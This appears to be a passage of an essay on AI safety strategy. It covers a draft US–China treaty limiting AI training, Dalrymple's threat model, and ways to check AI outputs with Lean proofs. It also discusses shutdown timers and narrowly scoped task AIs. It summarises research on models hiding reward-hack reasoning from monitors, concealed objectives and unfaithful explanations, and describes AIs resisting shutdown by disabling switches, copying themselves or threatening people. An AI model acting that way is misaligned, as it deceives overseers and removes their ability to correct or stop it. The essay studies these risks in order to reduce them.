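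This handles the detection dilemma better than Critch's immune system does. Nobody has to recognise a rogue AI from its behaviour on the internet, and a false alarm temporarily idles a data centre instead of triggering a missile strike on it. But the technical body would still have to keep revising its thresholds and its list of approved methods. In an emergency, its director could change some of the limits immediately, and the changes could stand for up to thirty days without the Council's approval. Anyone who wanted to weaken the agreement could try to influence these decisions without hacking any computers.

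#### Limits on research

The draft's most controversial part bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The researchers dislike the ban but consider it unavoidable. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² after a little over four years, and so would need no approval.

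The rate is also much faster than the one Ngo cited to Yudkowsky. At threefold a year, a job that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 46 in seven years, compared with about 2,300 at Ngo's rate.

Verifying a ban on research is harder than counting chips. The researchers estimate that about 5,000 technical staff work at the leading AI companies, and that only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview these people and track where they work, and governments could protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. This might expose a large secret programme. But the researchers acknowledge that a few people developing an entirely different method on ordinary computers could escape notice.

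#### Enforcement

The draft answers most of the questions Yudkowsky asked Critch. Countries that refuse to join lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If somebody tries to build superintelligence anyway, the draft's Protective Actions can include sabotage and airstrikes. States that take these actions may not use them as an excuse to seize territory or replace a government, and must say publicly what would make them stop.

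A country may leave after twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its larger groups of chips and the factory equipment that could produce more. The other countries may still attack it if it then begins a dangerous project.

Any one member may use force on credible evidence, and the Council reviews the decision afterwards. So even this process keeps something like a pivotal act in reserve, much as Bensinger guessed it would have to.

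#### Where it could fail

The rules are hard to enforce against the two leading countries. The Council can approve a surprise inspection, or find that someone broke the agreement, only by consensus. While the United States and China are its only members, either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. Each would still have its spies and satellites, and could treat the other's refusal as a sign of guilt. But they would then be handling the agreement's main dispute outside the Council, which is supposed to settle it.

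Small groups of chips are another weak point. The researchers think 100,000 chips in one place are easy to find and 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They chose a limit of 16, partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce.

The arithmetic about both parts and safeguards applies here. Inspections, sales records, satellites and whistleblowers are safeguards that back each other up, so a cheat has to get past all of them. The countries are like the parts that must all work, because one successful secret project anywhere could undo everyone else's restraint. The agreement can probably survive many failures of detection, but it would fail if a powerful country stopped caring whether it was caught.

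The agreement also has to come early enough. Its rules mainly prevent people from training new models, and they help much less against a dangerous model that already exists. If one did exist, inspectors would have to watch what people use AI for, which is harder and more intrusive. The researchers wrote in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much just by running, but that kind of judgement goes out of date quickly. The draft cites expert forecasts whose median dates for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033, so there may be little time to adopt this version of the agreement.

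The surveillance could also help an authoritarian government. The researchers accept this risk because they think the present course is worse and could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive only to readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon.

The lack of political will is more serious than any of these weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't exist yet and offer the agreement as an eventual goal. They have made the case that a process could work if governments wanted it to. A defender of pivotal acts can accept nearly all of that and still doubt that governments will want it in time.

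### The steps of 2026

The researchers also describe six possible stages leading to such an agreement and beyond it, which help in judging the diplomacy of 2026. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders jointly declare that they will not be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services, and their governments start tracking chips. In the second, the two governments set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports once a year, and give notice of very large training runs. They test inspections in the third, and the limits on training take effect only in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the problems of superintelligence and then building it safely.

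That September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to do the same. The draft agreement would also place auditors inside some organisations, but they would come from the American and Chinese governments and would enforce a ban. The outside evaluators Amodei proposed could tell the public how fast AI is advancing without having the power to slow it.

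At the end of the month, President Trump and six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). None of these measures limits what a company may train, and companies that didn't sign have no new duties. One signatory, Nvidia, designs most of the world's AI chips, and any later scheme to track those chips would need its help.

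The talks between the United States and China come closest to the draft's timetable. Axios reported, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), that the two countries had agreed on a dialogue, and the American announcement also included a channel for AI incidents. The dialogue could lead to the declaration in the draft's first stage, and the channel is part of the second. The channel is worth having in any case, because it might stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

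Together these steps don't yet amount to a pivotal process, because they don't limit what the least careful developer can build, but they could be the beginning of one. Nobody can tell at the time what the first steps of a process will lead to. A commenter raised the same difficulty about pivotal acts by asking Critch whether a single forum comment that eventually led humanity to safety would count as one. Advance notice of large training runs would be a more informative step, because each government could compare the other's declarations with its own intelligence from satellites and spies.

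## How far the plan may rest on theory or on reading the system's internals

A treaty can provide more time, but anyone using a powerful AI to end the danger must still decide when that AI is safe enough to use. MIRI's answer in 2017 was that developers should understand in detail how their system works. In *AI Neorealism* (2022), the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple ("davidad") posed the problem in a way that may demand less of developers. He asked for the best strategy for building an AI system that "helps us ethically end the acute ..." without creating catastrophic risks of its own that would be worse than the status quo.

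### Dalrymple's question

Dalrymple contrasts this with two more familiar questions. One is how an AI could come to share human values, down to everything people find good or beautiful. The other is how to make an AI reshape the world to fit whatever goal its operators give it. He thinks both could be useful subproblems, but he considers neither the top-level problem. Given how soon he expects powerful AI, he doubts that people have to solve either first.

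Unlike an AI that shared all human values, a system that answers Dalrymple's question would not need sensible views on art, animal suffering or the far future. It would only need to do its job and do little harm in the process. The question also involves comparing the system's risks with the risks of carrying on without it.

His threat model has five routes to a catastrophe from which Earth-originating life could never recover:

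- **Misuse.** People use an AI to destroy the world, or to take it over permanently and lock in their own values. An AI that only answers questions might be enough.
- **Power-seeking.** An AI destroys the world or takes it over on its own account, with advanced means of force. It may be pursuing its formal objective to a disastrous extreme, or a goal that it picked up in training by accident.
- **Economic squeeze.** AIs acquire nearly all the means of production through many transactions, each innocent by itself, until people have little say over resources.
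- **Superpersuasion.** An AI produces material that reliably makes people adopt its arbitrary goals.
- **Security dilemma.** New technology favours attack, and AIs can't make each other believable promises. Militaries that rely on AI then strike first and retaliate ever harder.

In the first and last of these, the AIs may be doing what their operators intend. In the last, obedience can even be part of the problem, because an AI can't make a binding commitment if its owners can redirect it later.

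Dalrymple makes what he calls a quasi-worst-case assumption about training, rather than trying to list every way things could go wrong. Training searches for a function from inputs to outputs that scores well, and usually many functions score equally well. He assumes that, among these, training produces the one with the worst implications for humanity's survival, across the class of worlds in which somebody might run it.

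Suppose a system trains only on jobs that take less than a day, and always stops when it should. A function that stops whenever the job is done fits this record, but so does one that stops after every short job and never after a long one. Dalrymple assumes that the developers get the second function, although an optimist might expect networks to learn the first because it is simpler. He presents this outcome as possible bad luck, not as a forecast. He doesn't want a plan to depend on which functions today's networks tend to learn, because that tendency may change abruptly as networks grow.

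The assumption is milder than a true worst case. The bad luck applies across a class of possible worlds and isn't tailored to the actual one, so developers can still gain something by hiding facts about the real world from a powerful model. Dalrymple is also concerned with whether the function the network computes gives capable but misaligned outputs on inputs unlike those in training, not with whether a deceiver is hiding inside the network.

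Dalrymple suggests two ways to make progress under this assumption. Developers can build a safety property into the training objective, so that functions without it are no longer among the top scorers. His example is a guarantee that the system will shut down within a set time, with arbitrarily high probability. Alternatively, researchers can prove properties of the particular function that training produced, in a form that still holds on unfamiliar inputs. Possible methods include model-checking, which searches through the states a system can reach, and regret bounds, which limit how far its decisions fall short of the best available. Dalrymple still uses theory, but he avoids relying on a theory that all networks trained in a certain way will turn out well.

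He thinks a good strategy should be a strong improvement for a coalition large enough to carry it out, roughly a weighted majority of the people whose decisions about AI matter. Each member, if as well informed as is feasible, should prefer it to the default according to their actual preferences. He is optimistic that such people could negotiate its adoption, and he thinks a strategy that fails this test would need unrealistic political victories. But most of the people who would bear the risk don't make decisions about AI, and an agreement among those who do wouldn't give the rest a say.

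### Forty per cent against eight

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year under the status quo carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the ten-year risk is about 40%. Now suppose that using a system has a 3% chance of immediately causing a catastrophe, but otherwise cuts the yearly risk to 0.5%. The chance of getting through ten years is then 0.97 × 0.995¹⁰, or about 92%, so the risk is about 8%.

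On these figures, the system would be worth using even if it were much more dangerous than that, as long as its own risk stayed below about 37%. Yudkowsky sets such a low bar in *AGI Ruin* for the same reason, since he thinks the alternative is nearly certain death.

The calculation is simple because it leaves a lot out, including consent. Someone who puts the yearly risk at 0.3% thinks humanity faces about a 3% risk over the decade. If the system cut that to a tenth but added its own 3% risk, the total would be slightly more than 3%, so this person would see no benefit in the gamble. People with such views may be wrong about the risk, but they would die with everybody else if the system failed.

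The status quo is also an easy standard for the system to beat. If a treaty cut the yearly risk to 1% and added no danger of its own, the risk over ten years would be just under 10%, which is nearly as good as the 8% and doesn't require anyone to trust an AI.

With the original figures, waiting a year to act would increase the total risk. The delay itself carries a 5% risk, so even if the year's work made the system perfectly safe, the total would rise from about 8% to about 9%. But if the system's own risk were 10% and a year's work could reduce it to 3%, waiting would lower the total from about 14% to about 12%.

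The biggest difficulty is that somebody has to estimate the 3% before anyone has used the system, and the whole comparison depends on the evidence for that estimate. If there is an even chance that the estimate is worthless and the true figure is 80%, the system's own risk is about 42% on average, and using it is worse than doing nothing.

### Four grounds for trust

Suppose an AI has designed the control software for a chemical plant, and the plant's owner wants to know whether to install it. There are four quite different kinds of evidence the owner might ask for:

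- A general guarantee is a theoretical result that every system built by a given method will be safe. Here it would be a theorem that an AI trained in this way never produces harmful designs.
- Interpretability is research that tries to read what a trained network represents and computes. Researchers would look inside the AI for signs that it was planning sabotage.
- Behavioural testing means running the AI in many situations and watching what it does. The owner might learn that its last thousand designs all worked.
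- An output check is a test or proof that one particular result is acceptable, whatever produced it. Engineers would prove that this software never lets the pressure exceed the safe limit.

Unlike the others, the output check establishes nothing about the AI's character. An AI that wants to blow up the plant can still produce software that provably will not do so.

A plan should use any of these kinds of evidence that it can get. It is harder to decide which ones it should depend on, meaning that the plan fails if the evidence doesn't arrive or turns out to be wrong. There are good reasons not to depend on a general guarantee or on interpretability, though the reasons differ in strength.

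#### Short time and a young theory

One reason is time. If the AI Futures Project is right that an automated AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, theorists would have to develop a complete theory of trained networks almost immediately. This argument is much weaker if the experts who gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 are right, because theorists would then have two decades.

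The state of the theory gives a firmer reason. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that people can in principle analyse a neural network exactly, because it is fully specified in mathematics and code. This is hard in practice because the network has millions or even trillions of parameters, trains on messy data, and follows an objective with no simple mathematical structure. Researchers can predict some regularities, such as that more computation tends to improve performance and that retraining a model on new data makes it forget old data. But these predictions mostly hold only in closely related settings.

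Nguyen compares theories of deep learning with the theory of gravity, which holds both on the Earth's surface and in the Moon's orbit. He says deep learning has some theories that apply so far beyond the cases they came from, but relatively few. A guarantee for the first AI able to end the acute risk period would have to apply well beyond the cases it was based on, because nobody will have seen such a system before.

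Safety engineers have reached a similar judgement. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that aircraft and railway engineers get most of their confidence in a system from understanding its design almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible at present for machine learning, and they call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative.

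#### What researchers can read in a network

Interpretability research had made real progress by 2025. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model arrived at particular answers. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation, then followed how patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning set off others. This gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

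One of their successes also shows that a model can misdescribe its own reasoning. When the model added 36 and 59, it used two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and the other for the last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one, which works but which it hadn't used.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a more practical test. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted an objective for the teams to find, and some of the useful clues came from the training data rather than the network. An auditor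 who finds no hidden objective in a real system can't tell whether the system has none or the audit missed it.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In one study, this reasoning often left out something that had decided the answer, though it looks easier to read than a model's internals. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

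Written reasoning can still expose bad behaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a second model could catch a first one cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning. They then penalised the first model during training for thoughts that revealed cheating. After enough of this training, it still cheated but stopped writing about it. Developers who want to keep this source of evidence must therefore avoid using it to train the model, which may be difficult for a company in a hurry.

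Better tools may well improve on all these figures. But the results support using interpretability as an alarm, since finding a hidden objective is a very good reason to stop, and don't support going ahead just because no hidden objective was found.

#### Good behaviour where somebody looked

If theory and interpretability fall short, developers may try to compensate with more testing. How much they need depends on how rare failures must be. As a rule of thumb, *n* independent tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses, at that confidence, therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby say critical computer-controlled systems are usually required to fail less than once in a billion uses, which would take about three billion tests.

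Those calculations also assume that the tests resemble the real use, and nobody can rehearse ending the acute risk period even a few times. Under Dalrymple's assumption about ties, training produces a system that behaves well wherever the developers tested and badly somewhere else, so more tests of the same kind don't help.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, called guards, at least some of which they can assure by conventional means. When a guard detects a fault, the system should fail safely, as a train does by stopping. This works best where a simple device can recognise danger. A guard for a self-driving car, by contrast, has to detect other vehicles, which probably requires machine learning too. They also warn that recovering after a failure, another standard strategy, doesn't directly apply where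 the harm would be irreversible. For a pivotal task, then, the check should come before anyone acts on the AI's output.

### Proofs from a model nobody has read

Mathematics has the cleanest output checks. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author writes each step as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that it follows from earlier steps. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that this makes a proof believable even if a model wrote it unsupervised, because readers need to trust only the kernel, which is small enough for people to audit. The source code of *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) runs to 1,945,081 lines, far too many for people to inspect one by one, but the kernel applies the same rules to every line, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

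OpenAI gave this method an unusually large trial in October 2026. On the 6th, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased internal model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). They covered 372 problems in algebra, geometry, computer science and other fields. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure at the end of November.

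A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), notes that all three came from a cluster without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims among other changes, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he worries about the majority that Lean hasn't checked.

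This comparison is limited evidence for Lean, because the three withdrawals go back to one mistake and OpenAI may have formalised the results that were easiest or that it was surest of. The way Lean works is better evidence, because its kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, including one with the wrong sign, however fluently the model explains it.

A mathematician can accept a Lean-checked theorem from a model even if nobody has read the model's internals or can vouch for its motives. They also don't have to extrapolate from evidence about weaker models, because Lean's kernel would check proofs from a model ten times as capable in the same way.

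Yudkowsky judged the proof-only AI safe but not pivotal. It relied on the same kind of check, but its operators never saw the proofs. OpenAI's proofs are public, and people study them for ideas. The kernel does not protect readers from any other effects the text might have on them.

The principle also applies outside pure logic. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) calls it "untrusted-finder, trusted-checker" and applies it to inequalities between matrices. An ordinary numerical program, which makes rounding errors, generates a candidate certificate that the inequality holds. A second step rounds the certificate to exact fractions, and Lean checks the exact version, so nobody has to trust the program that found it.

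Engineers can use such checks too. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a chain of them for a computer chip. Lean checks that the design files match the specification, and other automatic tools check that later versions of the design match those files. The tools differ because, as of August 2026, nobody had published a general way to bring Verilog, a common language for describing circuits, into Lean. An error could slip through wherever the tool changes, but people know where those places are. They don't know where errors could arise in a trained network.

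### What the checker can't settle

The proof checker Lean can verify a proof of a formal statement, but not whether the statement means what people think it means. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a formalisation in the physics of gases in which Lean accepted a statement about a whole class of functions. A human reviewer then noticed that the class contained only the zero function, so the statement was true but had almost no content.

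Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much work this leaves for people, using ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 with complete Lean proofs. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to only 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1, so people have far less to check if they only need to read the statements. But the statements introduced 218 definitions of their own where they could have used the ones in Lean's shared library, and an expert has to compare each new definition with the standard meaning. OpenAI's records described the review as "agent-reviewed", meaning that another AI had done it.

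One of the ten results was a claimed refutation of a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. Four weeks later, mathematicians were still arguing about whether it succeeded. The critique that started the argument may itself have been machine-written, and it apparently contained an error. The disputed statement was 223 lines long. Very few people know both the subject and Lean well enough to judge it, and their number doesn't grow as AI produces more proofs.

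Kallel and El Louadi argue that better software can't remove this last step, in which a person reads a formula and decides whether it means what they want. Before a machine can check that a formal statement matches an informal question, somebody has to write the question formally. Somebody then has to judge whether that version matches the informal question, which is the same problem again.

OpenAI's September 2026 Navier–Stokes result, on the equations of fluid flow, shows two ways a valid proof can mislead. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, objects that it deals with a fluid under a specially designed external force rather than one with no external force. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. In one place, the written proof states an estimate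 that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean code needs five.

They explain the danger with a school-level example. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave a chatbot a false proof of this that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have been wrong.

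Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. For a pivotal task, it is fairly clear that people must check the very thing they are going to use. If the AI supplies a verified controller and a friendly explanation of it, the proof covers the controller but not the explanation.

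Checking outputs can also take a lot of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the example of an OpenAI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that wasn't yet in Lean's library. The AI can write most of those lines, but the example suggests that checking could be even harder in fields that have no library at all.

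### The case for understanding first

Yudkowsky would reject a plan that treats deep understanding as optional. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that training alone can't align a powerful AGI, because in dangerous domains it will meet problems unlike those it trained on. Developers can test a system safely only while it is too weak to do great harm, so all their evidence comes from before it is powerful enough for the use that matters. Engineers could aim a rocket at the Moon without a trial run because they had a theory that held there as well as on Earth. If Nguyen is right about deep learning, AI developers mostly have no such theory, and the first real test of their system would come when failure could be catastrophic.

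This argument against relying on behavioural tests is very hard to answer, and Dalrymple's assumption about ties leads to the same conclusion. The argument is weaker against output checks, because people check each result afresh, however capable the system that produced it, rather than applying a verdict about weak systems to strong ones.

Capability still matters to output checks in other ways. If we apply Dalrymple's assumption to the check itself, the AI delivers the worst of all the plans that pass. A more capable AI searches more plans and is better at finding one that satisfies every written condition and is still a disaster. The specification then has to rule out every disaster without relying on the AI's good intentions. Mathematicians couldn't quickly agree on whether 223 lines of Lean captured one conjecture, and a specification of "does no unacceptable harm" would be much harder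 to agree on.

Checking the result also doesn't cover what the system does while it is working. It might attack the checker or the computers around it and never deliver a plan. Somebody therefore has to confine it while it works, and they need separate evidence that the confinement works. And many useful results have no formal check, including most political advice and most of what an AI might propose as alignment research.

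A defender of understanding would therefore be partly right to say that output checks still require deep theory, because someone has to write the specification. But that theory is about the task, rather than about the network, as a general guarantee would require. For chemical plants and computer chips, people have had decades to learn which conditions matter. For jobs that involve persuading people or reorganising a society, there is no mature science to base a specification on, so an output check would be little more than a formality. Dalrymple's later design, which checks plans against an explicit model of the world, depends on how good such a model can be.

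The other difficulty with putting understanding first is the time it takes. In the invented example, ten years of research at a 5% yearly risk would carry a 40% chance of catastrophe, even if the research ended in a perfectly safe system. A treaty that held the yearly risk to 1% would reduce that chance to just under 10%. People who think only deep understanding is enough therefore have a strong reason to want a halt first, which MIRI now asks for. Without a halt, somebody will probably use a powerful AI before anyone understands it, and it would be better if they gave it a job whose results they could check.

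## How a task and a system can be kept narrow

Checking an AI's plan before anyone uses it doesn't stop the AI from doing harm while it works on the plan, and the people who wrote the check may have forgotten something. Both problems are smaller if the AI has a narrow task and few abilities beyond what the task needs. Developers can limit the system, for instance by preventing it from modelling human minds, or limit the task, for instance by setting a deadline. Dalrymple relies mainly on limiting the task. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), he explains that he wants to contain the underlying AI's power and restrict what people use it for, rather than weaken the AI until it can do only small tasks.

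### Task AGI

A task AGI is a capable AI built to carry out limited tasks set by its operators. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts it with a sovereign AI, which pursues long-term goals. A limited task can be completed with a limited amount of effort, after which the AI gains nothing by doing more. Painting a car pink is such a task, but it stops being limited if the AI keeps adding coats to become more certain that the car is pink.

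A task AGI may be easier to make safe than a sovereign because it can ask its operators questions before and during the job, provided it notices that something is unclear. It also needs only enough power for the job, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. And its operators have less to explain, since describing how to cure cancer without killing patients is hard but probably much easier than describing everything people value. Still, Arbital suggests that building a task AGI instead of a sovereign might only turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

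The limits don't protect anyone from the operators, who are tempted to abuse their position every time they give a task AGI an order. The builders of a sovereign face that temptation mainly before they launch it.

A commenter on the entry, almost certainly Paul Christiano, thought that waiting for human orders would have large drawbacks and add little safety. He imagined a task AGI that is safe when it consults people, and a second version that usually predicts what they would say instead of asking them. As long as its predictions are accurate, he argued, the second version won't cause any catastrophe that the first would have avoided. He added that predicting that people won't order their own deaths doesn't take deep insight. Yudkowsky replied that getting a cautious AI to make a burrito is plausibly much easier than getting one to predict what people would think of burrito-making AI in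 the long run. He also worried that an AI looking for plans that people would approve might find a deadly one that they would approve by mistake.

Christiano's point about cost is strong for an AI that runs a business and makes thousands of decisions a day. It is weaker for a single job on which everybody's survival depends, because the operators can take the time to answer a lot of questions about it.

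### The least capability that suffices

Arbital's *Minimality principle* holds that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that will keep later AGIs from destroying the world. It ranks plans by how dangerous the thinking they require is, which may not match how alarming the actions look. On this view, a plan that needs enormous machines but only ordinary engineering could be safer than a quiet campaign of persuasion, because persuasion would require the AI to understand people in detail.

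Developers can apply the principle inside the AI as well. The AI might routinely search for ideas within one field but need the operators' permission to search across every field it knows, and they would check the results before it continued. Yudkowsky's general advice in *Limited AGI* (2017) is "don't run the search". A developer who does run a dangerous search has to make sure it returns a harmless answer.

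He also lists obstacles to keeping an AI narrow. Greater power helps with almost any goal, so an AI has many reasons to acquire it, and developers have to block each one. An AI can also often work out a particular skill from more general ones, so it may develop a skill that its developers left out.

A system with a limited goal can still contain processes that are not limited. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* gives the example of an AI that only has to fill a cauldron but has an internal process that tries to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible". That process can always put more effort into its own aim, even when the cauldron is full.

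### An AI that cannot model people

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that is not allowed to model minds in more detail than a few simple, approved models provide. This limit is meant to make it hard for the AI to manipulate its operators, since it would have only a crude picture of them. It is also meant to keep the AI from simulating people so faithfully that the simulations might be conscious and suffer, and to make self-improvement somewhat harder, because the AI couldn't closely study AI minds, including its own.

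The AI could still understand materials and machines extremely well, which might be enough for some pivotal acts. Yudkowsky's example of the fifty uploaded researchers uses an AI of this type. But such an AI couldn't help much with alignment research or with working out what people value.

Developers could enforce the limit in two broad ways. The AI could detect when one of its models is turning into a model of a mind and switch to an approved substitute. This is difficult because people affect so much of the world that even a good forecast of electricity demand contains some assumptions about them. Alternatively, developers could build an AI that uses known methods and doesn't modify itself, and approve each new subject before the AI starts on it. Arbital points out that this would take a lot of vigilance if the AI came to a new subject involving people every second.

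A sceptic who commented on the entry would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. The sceptic also thought that an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people must have something deeply wrong with it, which would probably cause trouble in some other way. That is a good reason not to rely on this limit alone. The loss of usefulness is also larger than it may sound, because the limit would exclude most of today's leading AI systems, since language models learn from vast amounts of human writing.

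### The strawberry test

The strawberry test checks whether developers can get a powerful AI to do one thing and then stop. The AI has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical to each other down to their cells but not their molecules, and then do nothing else. Nate Soares, who credits the test to Yudkowsky, discusses it in *A central AI alignment problem*.

The test requires a very capable AI, because nobody can copy a strawberry cell by cell today. If the AI makes the strawberries and doesn't pursue some other aim, its developers can direct it. If it then leaves the rest of the world alone, they can also limit what it does. Supporters of the test think the most promising pivotal acts are similar to this task in kind and difficulty.

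An instruction to do "nothing else" can't be literal, because the AI has to get the atoms it uses from somewhere. A sensible version of the instruction gives the AI a room full of equipment, or a football stadium if necessary, and asks it not to steer events outside that space.

Some critics think the test may be harder than the problem it represents. Nearly two people die every second, so an AI that cared about them would not want to stop after making a strawberry, and could fail the test out of kindness. Critics also find it hard to imagine training a very intelligent mind whose only wish is to copy one strawberry, since training it to make the first would probably lead it to make another.

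The objection about kindness matters less for a task AGI. Its operators want to keep the decisions for themselves, so they need it to stop even when it could do more good by continuing. The objection about training is more serious. Soares expects that an AI's abilities will at some point extend far beyond the situations it was trained in, and that its alignment will not carry over in the same way. So a system that had reliably stopped after a thousand small jobs might not stop after a large one.

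### A timer in place of a button

Most goals give an AI a reason to keep its shutdown button from working, so the button alone may not be enough to stop it. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're ...". In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley writes that a capable system might disable the switch, copy itself to other servers, make promises or threats, or block people's access to its power supply.

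Dalrymple would replace the shutdown button with a timer. The AI's score would not depend on anything that happens after the deadline, so it would gain nothing by continuing to run. He would also have the score give considerable weight to shutting down on time.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI can earn up to one point an hour for its work during a 24-hour run, and another 25 points if it is off at the end. It can earn at most 24 points from the work, so it would give up all of them rather than lose the 25 for being off. A short deadline also makes most kinds of power less useful to the AI. For example, a power station that takes three years to build doesn't help an AI that cares only about today. After each run, people can look at the results and change the next task, as long as they are still alive and able to think clearly.

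But a timer doesn't let the operators stop the AI early. If they notice something terrible in the third hour, the AI still has 21 hours of points to protect. A very fast AI could also do a lot of damage in a day.

The timer also has to cover whatever the AI has started. *TaskAGI open problems* gives the example of an AI that is told to abort while it is building nanomachines, which then have to switch off too. The entry suggests calling a plan "abortable" if the AI can, at any moment, quickly turn it into a low-impact plan. That definition needs a safe measure of impact, which nobody has yet.

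One reader asked Dalrymple what would keep the AI from persuading people to ignore the timer. He answered that the score gives it no reason to try, and that the danger arises only if training has produced a system that pursues something other than the score. He relies on formal verification to rule that out.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes another approach, in which developers train an AI to be neutral about when it gets shut down. Such an AI has preferences only between runs of the same length. It might prefer a ten-hour run with twenty cups of coffee to a ten-hour run with five, but wouldn't prefer either to a run that ends after two hours. Unlike the timer, this would help with early shutdown. However, the neutrality comes from training, so developers would need some assurance that it holds in situations the training didn't cover.

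### Dalrymple's rules for a bounded task

Dalrymple wants tasks for which a search can find the highest-scoring plan. An instruction such as "produce as much clean water as possible" has no best plan, since a larger plan would always produce more. He gives five rules for avoiding tasks like this.

The score should have a lower and an upper limit, or simply record whether a catastrophe happened. Without limits, tiny chances of enormous results can dominate the AI's decisions. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion points counts as much as a certain loss of a thousand, and an AI could spend all its time on such possibilities. Even with limits, the score's designers still have to define a catastrophe. A commenter imagined nanobots that take everything apart and build computers, which then use detailed records of the old world in a complicated calculation. Whether this is a catastrophe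 depends on what the computers are calculating, which is very hard to write into a score.

The AI should also score whole courses of events, including its own actions, not only the final state of the world. Otherwise, as Dalrymple says, the ends may always justify the means. A town with clean water ends up in much the same state whether the AI repaired the pipes or drove out half the residents. Scoring the whole course of events works only if somebody has written down which means are unacceptable. If a prohibition excludes the best plan, the next best may be nearly the same plan, changed just enough to comply with the prohibition's wording.

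The next rule is to give the AI no extra points for raising its probability of success above a cap. Even when the task is small, an AI can almost always make success a little more likely by gaining more power, because the world is uncertain. Dalrymple suggests a cap of, say, 98%.

He adds a penalty for departing from what would have happened anyway, because the easiest plan to find may involve a lot of power over things unrelated to the task. Finally, the AI should be deeply uncertain about what people will do, which is meant to keep it from controlling them to reduce the penalty.

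#### Two plans for one job

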